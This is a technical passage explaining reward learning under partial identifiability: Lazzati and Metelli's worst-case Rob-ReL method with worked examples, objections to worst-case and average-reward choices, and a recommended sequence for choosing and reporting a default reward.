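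### Measuring how bad the worst case is

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the worst-case approach by starting from the intended use. The observer specifies what it will produce, such as a policy or a prediction, and how large the loss would be under each possible true reward. It then chooses the output whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. The observer can judge from the size of that loss whether the data are good enough for the purpose. The tolerance test of Skalse and colleagues shows only whether the remaining ambiguity could matter at all.

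An observer can also use this approach to choose a reward. The reward with the best worst-case guarantee is a kind of centre of the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this centre may lie outside the set, in which case the chosen reward does not fit the demonstrations.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the difference in return between two given policies under the unknown reward. It finds the largest and smallest differences across all fitting rewards and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. In the West room, leaving returns 10 more than staying under A and 1 less under B, so the estimate is 4.5 and the error is at most 5.5. If B is multiplied by 20, leaving returns 20 less under B, so the estimate is −5 and the error is at most 15.

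One test of Rob-ReL used a simulated road with three lanes. A person called Alice values driving past a ball at 0.7, a triangle at 0.2 and a square at 0.1. Without access to these values, Rob-ReL had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, using six pieces of evidence that included a demonstration and several comparisons. The true difference was 0.39. The evidence was consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An algorithm that used an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

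The range includes negative numbers, so the evidence did not establish which way of driving Alice prefers. A best-case method would have given a single answer without showing this uncertainty.

Rob-ReL guarantees that, with finite data and with high probability, its error exceeds the best achievable worst-case error by at most ε and the maximum error it returns is accurate to within ε. The data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps and with 1/ε.

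The guarantee requires at least one reward that satisfies all the evidence with a margin. It therefore doesn't apply when the observer assumes the demonstrator is exactly optimal, because no one can do better than the best possible return. The observer has to allow the demonstrator's return to fall at least slightly short of the best. Rob-ReL also compares only two policies at a time and doesn't search for the best one, though Lazzati and Metelli describe how to extend it to some other uses.

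### Objections to each approach

A worst-case method ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the true reward is A and give the remaining 1 per cent to B multiplied by 20. Leaving the West room has an expected regret of 0.2, and staying has an expected regret of 9.9. But the largest possible regret is 20 for leaving and 10 for staying, so an agent using the worst-case method stays. Staying may be right if a loss of 20 would be a catastrophe. Otherwise, the agent accepts a 99 per cent chance of losing 10 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 20.

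The average reward has a different weakness, which is clearest when a deterministic optimal demonstrator has visited every state. The average reward is then 1 for the demonstrated action in each state and 0 for every other action. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the demonstrator's old policy is optimal under this reward in any new environment. If the demonstrator had shown its action in all 100 cells of the grid, the extra data would have made the agent less able to adapt to reversed controls, because the agent would press the button the demonstrator pressed in each cell and usually move in the wrong direction.

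For a soft-optimal demonstrator who reaches every state, the average reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Fu and colleagues avoided this fully shaped reward because it can fail in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this risk but argue that an observer with no further information must still choose a reward, and that this one minimises the average regret.

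That defence relies on an average that gives every policy equal weight, which treats the demonstrator's choices in different unvisited rooms as independent. In a building with ten such rooms and two actions in each, the chance that the demonstrator would head for the East room from all ten is then 1 in 1,024. But a demonstrator who wants to be in the East room would do that. Inferring a reward instead of copying a policy already assumes that the demonstrator has goals, and the prior leaves this assumption out.

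The prior is also neutral only in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which it favours one policy over another after the environment changes. The simple uniform prior favours some policies in a known building, but they show that it treats all deterministic policies equally on average if we choose the transition rule at random too. Whether a prior is neutral depends on what we want it to be neutral about, which we can't determine from the recordings.

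### An order of decisions

These difficulties are easier to handle if the observer decides what the reward is for before looking for the best one. If an agent will always start in the Hall of the unchanged building and makes no mistakes, rewards A and B are equally good.

The next step is to find out which freedoms can affect that use. If people sometimes push the agent into the West room, the observer can still ignore shaping, but the choice between A and B now matters. The size of the gaps also matters if some actions may become unavailable. If the doors may move, shaping matters too.

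For the freedoms that matter, collecting more data is better than applying any of the selection rules. One question to the demonstrator settles the choice in the West room, and demonstrations in other buildings can rule out shaped rewards such as C. Calculating the worst-case regret first helps the observer decide whether the effort is worthwhile. If that regret is 1.9, the observer may not need to ask.

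Some freedom in the choice of reward will usually remain, so the observer has to choose a default and report it. Economists do this when they report which action they used as an anchor. For the building, an engineer could write that no one has seen the demonstrator in the West room, that the agent will return to the Hall from there, and that this loses at most 1.9 in reward if every reward lies between 0 and 1. A user who knows that the demonstrator liked the West room can then correct the default before anyone pushes the agent in.
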